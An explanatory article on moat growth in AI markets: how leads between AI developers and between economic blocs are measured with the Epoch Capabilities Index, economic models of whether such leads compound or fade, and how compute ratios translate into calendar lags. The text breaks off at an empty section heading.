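# Moat growth in AI markets: whether a leader's lead widens over time, and what drives it

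## What a lead is and how its growth is measured

In business, a moat is a durable barrier that keeps rivals from taking a firm's customers and profits. The investor Warren Buffett popularised the term with the image of a castle surrounded by water. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, gives the usual examples: economies of scale, patents, high entry costs and a recognised brand. In 1999, Buffett advised investors to care less about how fast an industry would grow than about a company's competitive advantage and "the durability of that advantage".

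A lead is how far one developer, or one bloc of countries, is ahead of others on a given measure at a given date. The one ahead is the leader, and those behind are followers. A company can lead without any moat if rivals need only a few months to copy it, and a strong moat can help a company keep its customers after its product is no longer the best. Moat growth is the rate at which the leader's lead increases on a stated measure, and it is negative when the lead shrinks. The measure needs to be stated because people with different measures in mind can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the lead is growing.

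OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors build large AI models. A main input is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Performance rises predictably with compute, which is expensive and scarce, so *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) treats compute as a barrier to entry. Better methods get more out of the same chips, so researchers also speak of effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A company with a better model may earn more revenue, spend it on more compute and so build a still better model. This reinvestment loop tends to widen a lead.

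Diffusion works the other way, spreading a leader's knowledge and methods to its rivals through research papers, staff who change jobs, or the model itself. In distillation, a follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, considers this mainly a way to catch up rather than overtake. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run.

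### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, and it can measure a lead only for a while. When it is new, most models score near zero. A year or two later, the good ones all score near 100%, so their scores no longer show the differences between them. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one number. The most widely used index here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a combination of 41 benchmarks.

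Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, then B links A to C even though those two never sat the same test. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem with pupils who took different papers. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

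$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the table of known scores. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any trend over time in the results was not assumed in advance.

How large a lead looks on a single test depends on the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise with model capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A ten-point ECI lead therefore appears as 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

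The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete. A ten-point lead at that time therefore meant handling tasks about four times as long.

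Small differences on the ECI deserve little trust. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.5, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Their 90% intervals overlap almost entirely, running from about 159 to 166 and from 159 to 165. Scores also change when new results are added, because all the scores are estimated together. Another edition of the data puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, a difference of more than two points, which equals nearly two months of progress at the recent pace.

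A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

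In one outside check, *Messier* (2026), a separate collection of benchmark results for AI agents, fitted a simpler statistical model of the same family to its own data. It ranked 74 AI models in much the same order as the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be identical order). This supports the ECI's ordering, but a measure of moat growth also needs the distances between models, and the check provides little evidence about those because it deliberately left out absolute values.

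### Four measures of a lead

The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower in index points at one date. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two countries racing to build advanced AI, separates these measures because they can differ greatly. In its main scenario, the follower has a calendar lag of six months but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer because about four fifths of the follower's progress at the start comes from diffusion, which shrinks as the follower runs out of things to copy. These figures describe a scenario, not any real country, but the mechanism is general.

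The fourth measure is the share of revenue or users. Vipra and Korinek used visits to chatbot websites in July 2023, by which OpenAI was the clear leader. Share is the closest measure to what Buffett meant, since a moat protects customers and profits rather than test scores. A ranking by share can also differ from one by capability. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in revenue by the spring of 2026, but in Epoch AI's table for that April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost six points above Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best entry at the time. Businesses pay for particular uses, especially coding, and a general index may not reflect how well a model serves them.

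The first three measures are easy to convert into one another as long as the pace of progress stays constant. Epoch AI found that the frontier, meaning the best score any model has reached, has gained about 15 ECI points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 a month. At that rate, a follower 10 points behind is 8 months behind.

If the frontier's pace doubles to 2.5 points a month and the follower speeds up just as much, the gap stays at 10 points. The leader now covers 10 points in 4 months, so the lag falls from 8 months to 4, dropping by a month each month. If the follower instead keeps retracing the leader's path exactly 8 months late, it moves at the old pace for 8 months while the leader moves at the new one. Over that time the gap grows by 1.25 points a month, and it settles at 20 points.

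If the leader stops improving and a follower gains 1 point a month through its own research alone, the follower's catch-up time is 10 months for a 10-point gap and 20 months for a 20-point gap.

| Case | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time at 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier gains 1.25 points a month | 10 points | 8 months | 10 months |
| Pace doubles, gap stays the same | 10 points | 4 months | 10 months |
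| Pace doubles, lag stays the same | 20 points | 8 months | 20 months |

In the second case, the lead halves when measured in months but doesn't change when measured in points. In the third, it stays the same in months but doubles in points. All of these measurements are accurate. A constant gap in points can also mean a growing gap in hours. If ten points mean tasks four times as long, a leader at four hours and a follower at one will be at sixteen and four after each gains ten points, so the gap grows from three hours to twelve.

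The pace could plausibly double. The frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024, and the pace has nearly doubled since then. It may be rising again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend.

Real data also convert between points and months less neatly than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points, or four months, in the first months of 2026. At 1.25 points a month, 8 points would be more than six months. The figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps, when companies release models, so the lag depends on which release the follower has just matched. The lag also varies by skill. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in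 October.

### Permanent leads and compounding leads

A lead can be permanent but stop growing. Suppose a leader gains 1.25 points a month, while a follower gains 1 point from its own research and also closes 2.5% of the gap each month by copying. While the gap is small, there is little to copy, so the gap widens. At 10 points, copying adds 0.25 points a month, so both improve at the same rate and the gap stops widening. Gan's model behaves the same way when the leader improves at a constant rate. The gap approaches a fixed size if the leader improves faster than the follower does through its own research, and closes if it does not.

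A compounding lead keeps growing without leveling off, because being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. Reinvestment could produce this kind of lead if being ahead brings in revenue that the leader spends on extending it. AI that speeds up AI research could also produce one if the leader has the best AI for that research.

A bounded lead and a compounding lead look alike at first. If both start at 5 points and the compounding lead grows by 2% a month, both reach 6.3 points after a year. After six years, the bounded lead is 9.2 points and the compounding lead is 20.8. Each ECI score is uncertain by several points, so an observer cannot distinguish the two kinds of lead from a year or two of widening. That requires evidence about how much followers copy the leader and how much a lead helps the leader extend it.

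### Two predictions from 2023

The argument over AI moats took its present form in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. GPT-4, released that March, topped the ECI for about a year, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In early April, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), the company wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and planned to spend a billion dollars on "Claude-next", a model ten times more powerful than those of the day. The deck claimed, in effect, that a lead compounds. It forecast that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. The deck was meant to raise money, but Anthropic was not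 alone in this view. VentureBeat quoted an internal email by the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace, who thought that the first company to bring out a product would win in the long run and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks".

A memo containing the opposite prediction was circulating inside Google that same month. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Daniel named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Sernau's case began with LLaMA, a Meta model whose parameters had leaked in March. Within weeks, outsiders were adapting it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model and cost around $100 a time. One result, Vicuna, cost $300 to train and used conversations that ChatGPT users had posted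 online, an early case of distillation. Sernau also argued that Google could not keep its methods secret because its researchers kept leaving for competitors, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

Sernau granted that Google's models were still slightly better but thought the gap was "closing astonishingly quickly". Scores on the ECI, which did not exist then, suggest that the gap was still large. Epoch AI's table puts Vicuna at 94, GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model behind the free ChatGPT) at 113 and GPT-4 at 126. Scores for models that old are uncertain by about ten points either way, but Vicuna's 32-point gap to GPT-4 is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Sernau relied on a different kind of evidence, such as a test in which more than half the time users either preferred a small open model to ChatGPT or had no preference. Small models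 had come close in casual conversation but were still far behind on hard problems, and Sernau mistook their progress in conversation for progress on hard problems.

Vipra and Korinek responded to the memo that September by distinguishing the frontier from the rest of the market. At the frontier they found barriers to entry, chiefly the huge fixed cost of training, and a tendency towards monopoly. Behind the frontier they expected intense competition, much as Sernau did. *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the technology analyst Benedict Evans was by then defending a version of the memo's argument, with access to capital as the one exception.

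Neither prediction included a measure or a rate, so both are hard to score. Sernau's can be read as a forecast that free models would match the best paid ones, and in late 2026 they still trail by some months. The deck's forecast is about the cycles after the 2025 and 2026 models, so it is only now starting to be tested. When Mantell and Stewart wrote in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for the top ECI score. The tie is evidence against a single company pulling away, but the deck's forecast was about "companies", so a small group pulling away from everyone else would still fit it.

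## A model of when a lead widens and when it shrinks

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models whether a head start in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can do, fades or grows. The outcome depends on two forces, the leader's gain from being ahead and the follower's catching up. Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to close it. The model assumes AGI exists and describes two economic blocs, such as countries or alliances, rather than two companies.

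### Three gaps and the income gap

The model tracks three gaps between the leading bloc and the following bloc. The gap in technology quality, *x*, compares how productive each unit of work is. The gap in deployment, *z*, compares how much AI labour each economy uses. The gap in hardware, *h*, compares the capacity of the chips, data centres and power supply that run the AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

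Income also depends on ordinary capital per person, *k*, such as buildings and machinery. The income gap is a weighted sum:

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta k + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

Δ means the leader's value minus the follower's, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader has twice the follower's technology quality, one and a half times its deployed labour, and the same amount of capital. The leader's income is then about 2.2 times the follower's, and it rises to three times once the leader's capital has grown in line with its productivity.

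Three equations give the speed at which each gap changes, per year:

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\dot{\Delta z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau \max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

$$\dot{\Delta h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
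| λₓ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Extra deployment that better technology brings | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Drag on deployment when hardware is short | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Extra hardware that higher income pays for | 0.003 to 0.1 |

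The advantages φ, ξ and ψ come from causes outside the model, such as better research institutions or lighter regulation. In the simulations, they last between three months and two years and then fade.

The three λ terms describe how a gap changes when nothing else acts on it. A negative value means the gap shrinks. If λₓ is −0.14, for example, half of a technology lead disappears in about five years as knowledge spreads to the follower. A positive λₓ means better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh that diffusion. AI forecasters call this an intelligence explosion.

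The remaining terms connect the gaps. Running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI is cheaper and more reliable, so people use more of it (ρ). AI produces this data and experience only when it has hardware to run on, so β multiplies the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. The income gap widens the hardware gap because extra income pays for more hardware (μ).

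The hardware limit is cruder than it looks because it compares the leader's lead in deployment with its lead in hardware, rather than its deployment with the chips it has. A leader with spare chips therefore still counts as short of hardware if its deployment lead is bigger than its hardware lead.

### Fast or slow capital, slack or binding hardware

With fast capital, investment immediately goes where it is most productive. If both blocs pay the same price for capital, the income gap equals Δx + Δz. Sytsma treats this as an upper limit on speed, since rival blocs rarely share a capital market. With slow capital, each bloc builds up its stock from savings, and the capital gap moves towards the income gap at the rate capital wears out, 7 to 12% a year. At 10%, the capital gap gets halfway to its final level in about ten years.

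Hardware is slack when the deployment gap is no larger than the hardware gap, and binding when it is larger. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases:

| | Slack hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Technology and deployment reinforce each other, and income follows at once | Hardware limits deployment, and higher income quickly pays for more hardware |
| Slow capital | The same loop decides the outcome, but the income gap opens later | The loop through income and hardware runs with a delay |

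A lead can pass from one case to another. A leader may start with enough hardware and then run short as its deployment grows.

When hardware is slack, slow capital cannot stop a lead from compounding. Capital affects income, but in this case neither affects technology or deployment, so the technology and deployment gaps grow or shrink just as they would with fast capital.

### The threshold with slack hardware

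Take the case with slack hardware after the outside advantages have ended. Suppose both gaps erode when left alone, and write the erosion rates as positive numbers, $d_x = -\lambda_x$ and $d_z = -\lambda_z$. The equations become

$$\dot{\Delta x} = -d_x \Delta x + \beta \Delta z, \qquad \dot{\Delta z} = \rho\,\Delta x - d_z \Delta z$$

A technology lead of a given size can sustain a deployment lead of ρ/d_z times that size, because at that point the deployment it adds equals the deployment lost to erosion. That deployment lead in turn adds βρ/d_z times the technology lead each year, while erosion removes d_x times it. The technology lead therefore grows only if

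$$\beta\rho > d_x d_z$$

To find how fast, suppose both gaps grow at the same yearly rate *g*. Substituting this into the two equations gives

$$(g + d_x)(g + d_z) = \beta\rho$$

This equation has two solutions. The larger one matters in the long run, because it belongs to the part of the lead that fades most slowly or grows fastest.

With erosion rates of 0.2 for technology and 0.3 for deployment, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

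| Feedback product βρ | Long-run rate *g* | What happens to the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −0.044 | Half disappears in about 16 years |
| 0.06 | 0 | They stay the same |
| 0.09 | +0.054 | They double in about 13 years |

Without any feedback, half the technology gap would close in three and a half years. Feedback too weak to widen a lead can still make it last several times longer.

Above the threshold, the gap between leader and follower can grow slowly. If it grows about 5% a year, a leader with 10% more income than the follower would have about 32% more after twenty years. Because the gaps are measured in logarithms, the ratio of incomes grows faster later on.

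For a lead to fade in Sytsma's model, λₓ + λ_z must be negative and λₓλ_z − βρ must be positive. When both gaps erode, both λs are negative, so the first condition always holds. Their product is positive, so the second condition becomes the comparison above. If λₓ is even slightly positive while λ_z is negative, λₓλ_z is negative and the second condition fails at any level of feedback. Self-reinforcing technology therefore always makes the lead compound in this model, even when it is weaker than the erosion in deployment.

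### A constant advantage below the threshold

Once the outside advantages have gone, a lead below the threshold shrinks to nothing. If an advantage never goes away, the lead settles at a fixed size instead. With a constant advantage φ in technology and none in deployment, the gaps stop changing at

$$\Delta x^* = \frac{d_z\,\phi}{d_x d_z - \beta\rho}, \qquad \Delta z^* = \frac{\rho\,\phi}{d_x d_z - \beta\rho}$$

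Suppose the advantage adds 0.05 a year, and β and ρ are both 0.2. With the same erosion rates as before, the technology gap settles at 0.75 and the deployment gap at 0.5. With fast capital, the leader's income is then about 3.5 times the follower's. If β and ρ were zero, the same advantage would leave the leader only 28% ahead.

The bounded lead in Gan's model has a simpler formula, (ν − *a*)/δ, where ν is the leader's speed, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap the follower closes by copying. Sytsma's equation for technology has the same form when β is zero.

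A bounded lead can still be very large, because the denominator approaches zero as the feedback product approaches the threshold. With a product of 0.055 instead of 0.04, the same small advantage would eventually produce an income gap of about 200 to 1, although getting halfway there would take almost 70 years.

### When hardware is scarce

A hardware shortage helps the follower at first because it slows the leader's deployment. But it also gives the leader a use for its higher income, buying hardware that the follower cannot afford. The reinvestment loop then runs through hardware, which lets the leader deploy and learn more, improve its technology, and earn more income to spend on hardware.

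With fast capital and $d_h = -\lambda_h$ as the erosion rate for hardware, this loop compounds when

$$\beta\mu > d_x(d_h - \mu)$$

The reinvestment rate μ appears on both sides because new hardware raises income even before anyone has learned from using it. With erosion rates of 0.2 for technology and 0.3 for hardware, and β at 0.5, the lead compounds if μ is above roughly 0.086. The lead grows by about 2% a year when μ is 0.1 and shrinks when μ is 0.05. Sytsma treats the case with slow capital as too complicated for a simple rule, but the conditions in the report's appendix reduce to this threshold when technology and hardware leads both erode on their own.

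Sytsma matches μ to the share of a bloc's output that goes into AI infrastructure. The values range from 0.3%, based on global cloud spending in late 2025, to 10%, a wartime level of effort. At 0.3%, the loop can compound only if a technology lead erodes by less than about 3% a year, even with the strongest learning and the slowest hardware erosion in Sytsma's ranges. The loop therefore matters only if AI takes up a far larger share of the economy than it did in 2025.

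### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these coefficients for AGI, so Sytsma drew each one independently at random, with every value in its range equally likely. The 4,000 simulations each cover twenty years and are divided among four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and the two speeds of capital.

About a fifth of the runs were convergent, meaning the lead would eventually disappear. The rest were divergent, and Sytsma counted how many reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20. If the blocs start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a gap that large.

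About 40 to 60% of runs reached a hundredfold gap, depending on the head start and the speed of capital. With fast capital, the share rose from 46% for a three-month head start to 62% for a two-year one. The share of runs that converged hardly changed, so a longer head start made divergence more extreme but not more common. This is because the threshold for divergence depends on the coefficients, not on the initial lead. In divergent runs that stayed below a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after twenty years.

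Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λₓ, or self-reinforcing progress at the frontier. The other 82 reached it through accumulation alone, 80 of them through the loop between income and hardware and only two through the loop between technology and deployment. The second loop seldom lasts long enough by itself because growing deployment usually runs short of hardware. A companion article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years through accumulation. The fastest runs took about three years.

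These shares depend on the ranges, above all the range for λₓ, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which made five eighths of the draws positive. Since a positive λₓ produces divergence in all four cases, at least about 62% of the runs had to diverge, whatever the other coefficients were. Nearly four fifths of the runs with a positive λₓ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Had the range stopped at zero, the share of runs reaching that gap would have been around 5% instead of 50%. Sytsma checked that the results barely change with capital's share of income, the depreciation rate or the hundredfold cutoff, but none of those choices matters nearly as much as the range for λₓ.

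The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. Sytsma then counts half of the extra progress towards technology quality, and a quarter of that as a lasting gap. The result is 0.53 a year, rounded down to 0.50.

Using that number for λₓ has two problems. First, the calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research, and a follower that did the same would cancel much of the advantage. Second, the number is a difference in growth rates, an amount added to the gap each year, so it belongs in φ, whereas λₓ multiplies the gap. The two uses give the same result only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, using the number as λₓ makes the gap grow faster than the calculation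 supports. How strongly AI speeds up AI research is the main thing to find out before relying on the 40 to 60%.

### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt. In each run that had reached a hundredfold gap, the follower adopted the policy when the leader's income first reached five times its own, and kept it until year 20.

One policy, full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and construction. In the model, it weakens learning and reinvestment, increases the effect of hardware shortages, and lowers λₓ and λ_h. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It reduces deployment and the learning that comes from it but does not change λₓ. Each policy has weak, medium and strong versions.

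| Policy, starting at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing progress | Hundredfold gap avoided, accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

The columns differ because of the threshold. An accumulation loop has several links, and weakening a few of them together can bring it back below the threshold. Self-reinforcing progress ends only when λₓ turns negative, and strong denial lowers λₓ by just 0.06. Only 12% of the positive values in the range are within 0.06 of zero, roughly the share of cases in which strong denial worked. The low success rate therefore reflects the size of the policy effect Sytsma assumed as well as the nature of self-reinforcing progress.

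"Avoided" also means only that the gap had not appeared by year 20, so it includes some gaps that would have arrived later. The accumulation runs that still reached a hundredfold gap under strong denial took almost seven years longer on average. But delay alone cannot explain most of the avoided gaps, because 86% of the accumulation runs under strong denial finished with a gap below fiftyfold.

Sytsma concluded from runs with different starting points that early action matters more than forceful action. The evidence for this is strongest where progress is self-reinforcing. Strong denial worked about a quarter of the time there if it started early, and its success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. The evidence is weaker for accumulation, where force mattered at least as much as timing. Strong denial lost little of its effect when it began somewhat later, and at a fixed fivefold gap it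 worked three times as often as weak denial.

### Constant coefficients and perfect substitution

Every coefficient except the fading head start stays constant during a run. Sytsma acknowledges that a follower may close a larger share of the gap each year as the gap widens. Allowing for this would make divergence less common and would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. It is therefore safest to read the exponential growth above the threshold as describing only how a lead starts to grow.

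Diminishing returns could also close a gap over time. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models several AI developers, each dividing its investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to beat its rivals as often as possible. It identifies conditions under which diminishing returns make their performance converge. In its data, more developers cluster near the top over time, although they keep their particular strengths. In Sytsma's terms, λₓ would fall as the technology matures.

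A constant coefficient can hide changes that favour the follower even when the gap stays the same. In a scenario by Gan, two countries pause their AI development together, while their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. The capability gap stays fixed, but the time the follower would need to catch up if it broke the pause falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

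The two models also assume very different rates of diffusion. In Gan's model, the follower closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month, which halves the gap in six and a half months if the leader stands still and the follower does no research of its own. At the fastest rate of erosion that Sytsma allows for technology, halving the gap takes more than two years. Gan chose a value to fit the scenario's assumed lag and catch-up time, and Sytsma drew on estimates of how quickly research in general loses its value, so neither rate was measured in AI. Part of the difference is real, because copying an AI model takes less time than raising the quality of technology across an economy. Using Gan's rate in the worked example with slack hardware would raise the threshold for the feedback product from 0.06 to 0.38.

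The assumption that AI can replace human labour perfectly affects when a lead can compound more than whether it can. Under this assumption, each additional unit of AI labour is as useful as the last. If AI still needs people to work alongside it, extra deployment adds less, and every feedback that depends on deployment weakens. Sytsma derives a factor for this that rises from near zero, when AI does little of the work, to one, when it does almost all of it. The factor is one half when AI and people contribute equally, which would cut the feedback product in the worked example from 0.09 to 0.045 and turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. A loop that is too weak to compound today could become strong enough later, with no change in β or ρ, because AI does more of the work.

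### From blocs to companies

Neither Sytsma's model nor Gan's has a parameter for moat growth. The closest equivalent in Sytsma's model is *g*, the rate at which the gaps grow after the head start ends, which depends on the other coefficients. In Gan's simpler version, it is ν − a − δG, where *G* is the gap, so it falls steadily as the gap widens. An analyst who enters moat growth into a forecast as a fixed number is therefore assuming what both models are meant to calculate.

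Sytsma's equations describe blocs, so they need changes before they apply to companies. A bloc pays for hardware out of its own economy, but a company can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, which weakens the link between current income and future hardware. Companies in one country also hire each other's staff and buy from the same chipmakers, which makes erosion faster and hardware gaps harder to keep. But a company can also keep its best model to itself and use it to speed up its own research, and a strong enough feedback loop could outweigh these effects.

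*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the threshold to many developers, using a table of how strongly each developer's progress feeds its own later progress and that of every other developer. The threshold depends on the whole table. More research effort speeds everyone up but, in the simplest version, does not move the threshold. In a scenario where laboratories have strong internal feedback loops and share little, small differences in the strength of those loops add up over successive rounds, and the laboratories' capabilities gradually drift apart. This model is closer than Sytsma's to competition between AI companies, because every laboratory has its own loop and the lead depends on the differences between these loops.

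*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches a very different result by modeling two equally capable developers. Each month, both decide whether to pay for a new release at the frontier or let their current AI model age. They never release in the same month, and the lead alternates between them. It changes hands eight to twelve times a year when releases are cheap, and two or three times a year when they cost about ten times as much. Neither developer pulls away, because the frontier advances at a fixed pace and either can reach it by paying the same price. The leader earns more profit, but in this model the profit does not make its next release any better. If developers could reinvest profit to improve their next release, and the effect were strong enough, the lead could compound instead of alternating.

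## Computing power

AI companies use computing power to train new models, run experiments that improve later ones, and serve users. A company with more of it can train on a larger scale, test more ideas and take on more customers. It can also run a model longer on each problem, which improves the answers up to a point. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development, including training.

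Epoch AI found that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, much smaller Chinese developers, spend far more on experiments than on the final training runs that produce their released models. Experiments need a lot of compute because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at scale. A company with more chips than its rivals can therefore develop better methods too.

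### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, both use it equally well, and effective compute grows *G*-fold a year for both. The lag is the time the leader's effective compute took to grow *R*-fold, so

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

If *G* is 12, a leader with 10 times the follower's compute is 11 months ahead, and one with 20 times as much is 14.5 months ahead. Doubling the ratio adds only a little over three months because effective compute doubles in that time.

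A follower's lag behind the leader widens only if the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's rises. If that ratio is constant, the lag is too, however large the ratio is. If the ratio doubled every year, the lag would grow by a little over three months a year.

A *G* of 12 is close to current estimates. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses growth rates of about 4.1-fold a year for the compute in the largest training runs and 2.8-fold for the gains from better algorithms and data. Their product is 11.5, which puts the lag at 11.3 months for a ratio of 10 and 14.7 months for a ratio of 20. The compute rate also matches recent data on OpenAI, whose total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, or 4.1-fold a year. The rate for algorithms and data is less certain because it comes from research published in 2024.

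*G* may also fall, which would lengthen the lag that a given advantage in chips produces. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading developers can outgrow that supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for less than a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power eventually grew only 2.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving as fast as before, *G* would be 7, and a tenfold ratio would mean a lag of 14 months.

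The frontier score on the ECI rises by about 15 points a year. If growth in effective compute accounts for all of that rise, a tenfold difference in effective compute corresponds to about 14 points.

Followers often trail by less than the formula predicts. For example, a follower might have a tenth of the leader's compute but be only four months behind. Four months ago, the leader had about 1/2.3 of its present effective compute. To match that level, the follower must use its compute about 4.4 times as efficiently as the leader does now. Copying and distillation could account for much of this difference, since Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold.

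### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model of any given quality. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that this need not help followers catch up. They treat performance as a function of the money a developer spends on training compute, and efficiency gains raise the performance that a given amount of spending buys.

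The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys better performance, so the biggest spender has trained a better model by the time a small developer can afford to reproduce last year's best one.

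Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows by about 36% a year. Together with the 2.8-fold gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given result 3.8-fold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $260 million next year and $18 million in three years. A developer with $100 million to spend could match today's run after 21 months. But by then, a leader still spending $1 billion would get ten times as much effective compute as it does today, so it would still have ten times as much as the smaller developer.

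This argument assumes that developers keep their spending constant, benefit equally from efficiency gains, and use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that the first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, because the biggest investors have raised their spending faster than others and can keep their discoveries secret. Some algorithmic advances also work better at larger scale, which has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending. The third assumption overstates the advantage, because anyone can use an open-weight model without paying to train it.

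Pilz and colleagues also expected leaders to lose their advantage wherever performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains a leader almost nothing, while the cost of matching the leader keeps falling. They expected leaders to keep their advantage in zero-sum competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, because whoever has a slightly better model can take most of the reward.

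### Whether a fixed ratio matters less as everyone scales

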